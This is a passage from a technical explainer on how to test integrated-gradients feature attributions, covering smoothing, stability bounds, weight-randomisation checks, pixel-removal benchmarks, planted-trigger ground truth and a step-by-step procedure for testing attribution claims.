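Averaging over noisy copies of the input removes rapid fluctuations in the gradient. Replacing the model with its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 in each feature shrinks the ripple by a factor of $e^4$ and changes the ripple's attributions from 1 and −1 to about 0.02 and −0.02. However, these attributions describe the averaged model, so they hide the ripple if the deployed network has it.

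Other defences change the network itself. Lin and colleagues list weight decay, smoother activation functions and training that penalises the Hessian. A lower Hessian also reduces the number of steps needed to approximate the integral, so penalising it can make attributions faster to compute as well as more stable.

Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions has less consistent effects. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it made attributions more stable under random noise, but less stable relative to changes in the logits. They then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps, which recovered part of the loss. For integrated gradients, with lower values better:

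| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

This measure compares the change in the attributions with the change in the logits. A network whose logits hardly move can therefore score badly even if its attributions have become steadier. Accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with blurring added. In the accompanying study, 65 people found the blurred network's maps more trustworthy, but their opinion isn't evidence that the maps describe the network correctly.

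### Bounds on the deviation

Three papers bound the change in attributions when the input moves by a small vector $\eta$. Wang and Kong use the derivative of the attributions at the input. Bhusal et al. and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* use limits on slope and curvature.

| Source | Bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kong | $s\,\|\eta\|$, with $s$ the largest singular value of $J$ | attributions change linearly near the input |
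| *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* | $(K + \tfrac12 L\|\Delta\|)(1 + R)\,\|\eta\|$ | slope at most $K$ and curvature at most $L$ everywhere |
| Bhusal and colleagues | $(K + \tfrac12 L\|\Delta\|)\,\|\eta\|$ | a network with one layer |

One can compute Wang and Kong's bound for a real network after replacing each ReLU with softplus, so that second derivatives exist. On CIFAR-10 with their most stable type of training, the average deviation was 0.024 and the average bound was 0.169. Depending on the dataset and the training, up to 6.2% of attacked attributions deviated by more than the bound. Multiplying the bound by a correction factor, measured at one perturbation per image, made it cover every attack tested, but this doesn't guarantee that it covers other attacks. For the ripple at $(1,1)$ and the attack above, the linear assumption gives a bound of 0.031, but the attributions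 move by 1.41.

The bound for a one-layer network has the same form as the limit derived from $J$ for networks of any depth, except that it contains the length of $\Delta$ instead of its largest entry. This makes a big difference for images. If 150,000 pixel values all differ from the baseline by 1, the largest entry of $\Delta$ is 1, but its length is about 390.

Unlike integrated gradients, the entropy-regularised method divides the change in output at each step among the features with weights proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$. The extra term $R$ in its bound shrinks as the temperature $\tau$ grows. The paper reports attributions about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method on average, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than those of integrated gradients. But the weights also approach equality as $\tau$ grows, and giving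 every pixel the same share is very stable but provides no information about the network. Evidence of stability therefore needs to be accompanied by a test of whether the attributions describe the model.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Some methods failed this test. The result for integrated gradients was mixed because the ranking of the pixels changed but the outline of the photographed object remained visible.

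The factor $\Delta_i$ explains the outline. Suppose a linear model is applied to an image that is half black and half white, with a black baseline. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights give attributions with a correlation of zero, but the absolute attributions, which many heat maps show, have a correlation of 0.47 because every black pixel gets an attribution of zero under both sets. The test is therefore more informative if it keeps the signs and is also run separately on the average gradient, without $\Delta_i$. Passing it shows only that a method depends on the weights, and such a method can still describe the network badly.

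A less drastic variant compares networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. *Signal or noise?* compared electrocardiogram classifiers this way and found an average correlation of 0.52 between their attribution maps, across the methods it tested. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few segments should matter, the correlation was 0.57. The paper relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom covers only networks with the same output for every input. Equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a signal, and correct attributions should then differ. Whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the attribution methods, a map from one network is weak evidence about what matters in the heartbeat itself.

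### Removing features

Deleting pixels creates images unlike the training data, so the score may drop because the image is unusual. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, removing these pixels should remove the useful information and make accuracy fall quickly. Integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, while some methods that averaged squared gradients over noisy copies of the image did better.

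However, retraining tests a new network instead of the original one. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct attribution ranks that one first. Once that pixel is removed, the new network can learn to use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct attribution gets a poor score. The new network can also learn to infer the label from the shape of the removed region, for example if the method tends to remove wings from birds and wheels from cars.

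Insertion and deletion curves come from restoring or removing pixels without retraining the network. The entropy-regularisation paper compares its method (ERIG) with integrated gradients (IG), using a black baseline and 200 steps:

| Network | Insertion, IG | Insertion, ERIG | Deletion, IG | Deletion, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.489 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.456 |
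| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.412 | 0.467 | 0.363 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.591 | 0.726 | 0.537 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.732 | 0.679 | 0.556 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better, so integrated gradients does worse in every comparison here. On ResNet101, though, it scored best of the six methods on a related test that restores pixels to a blurred image and records accuracy, with 0.684 against 0.661 for ERIG. The starting image evidently affects which method scores best.

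As the paper notes, these scores depend only on the order of the pixels. Squaring a set of positive attributions would break completeness but leave every curve unchanged. A good curve can therefore support the claim that the top pixels matter to the model's score, but not the claim that they account for 46% of it.

### Planted ground truth

If the experimenter decides which features matter, attributions can be compared with a known answer. The simulation with planted genetic variants was a test of this kind, and straight-line attributions did much worse when the variants interacted. Errors in such a test can come from the attribution method or from a network that did not learn the planted rule. Using a backdoor reduces this ambiguity. The experimenter trains the network to give a certain label whenever a small trigger appears, confirms that adding the trigger changes the label, and checks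 whether the attributions highlight the trigger. The result applies to that trigger, which may be much simpler than the patterns the network uses elsewhere.

The test also depends on whether the conclusion is about the model or the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises integrated gradients and many other methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The best prediction of the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, and integrated gradients gives $x_2$ an attribution of $-\Delta_2$. It would be wrong to conclude from this that $x_2$ is related to the signal, but right to conclude that the model uses $x_2$, which can be confirmed by changing $x_2$.

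### A procedure for testing a claim

1. **State the claim** so that it predicts a result. "Income matters" is too vague. "Raising this applicant's income by 10% would raise the score by at least 0.05" can be wrong.
2. **Choose the intervention that would refute it.** The replacement values should be ones that the claim is about, and the choice should come before any look at the results.
3. **Run it on the model**, with a control. If deleting the five highest-ranked words lowers the score by 4 and deleting five random words lowers it by 3.5, the ranking has added little.
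4. **Report the error**, meaning the difference between the predicted and the measured effect, for typical inputs and for the worst ones.

The intervention depends on the claim:

| Claim | Intervention |
|---|---|
| raising the feature raises the output | raise it by the amounts in question |
| the network ignores the feature | vary it over its plausible range, with different values of the other features |
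| these features produce the output | keep only them, then remove only them |
| the explanation holds for similar inputs | search for small changes that alter the attributions |
| the feature is related to the outcome in the world | collect new data or run an experiment outside the model |

In the running example, someone might use the average slope of 2.5 to predict that lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 will lower the output by 2.5. The output actually falls by 4, to $F(1,3) = 4$, so the prediction has the right direction but underestimates the change by 1.5. The bound on the subset error indicates how large such errors can get when whole sets of features are kept or removed. For the components of a language model, patching measures the effect.

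Other people can repeat the test only if they know how the attributions were defined. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose. They trace common failures to choices such as the reference input, the path and the distribution of perturbed inputs. The same report should also give the measured effects, including those that went against the claim.
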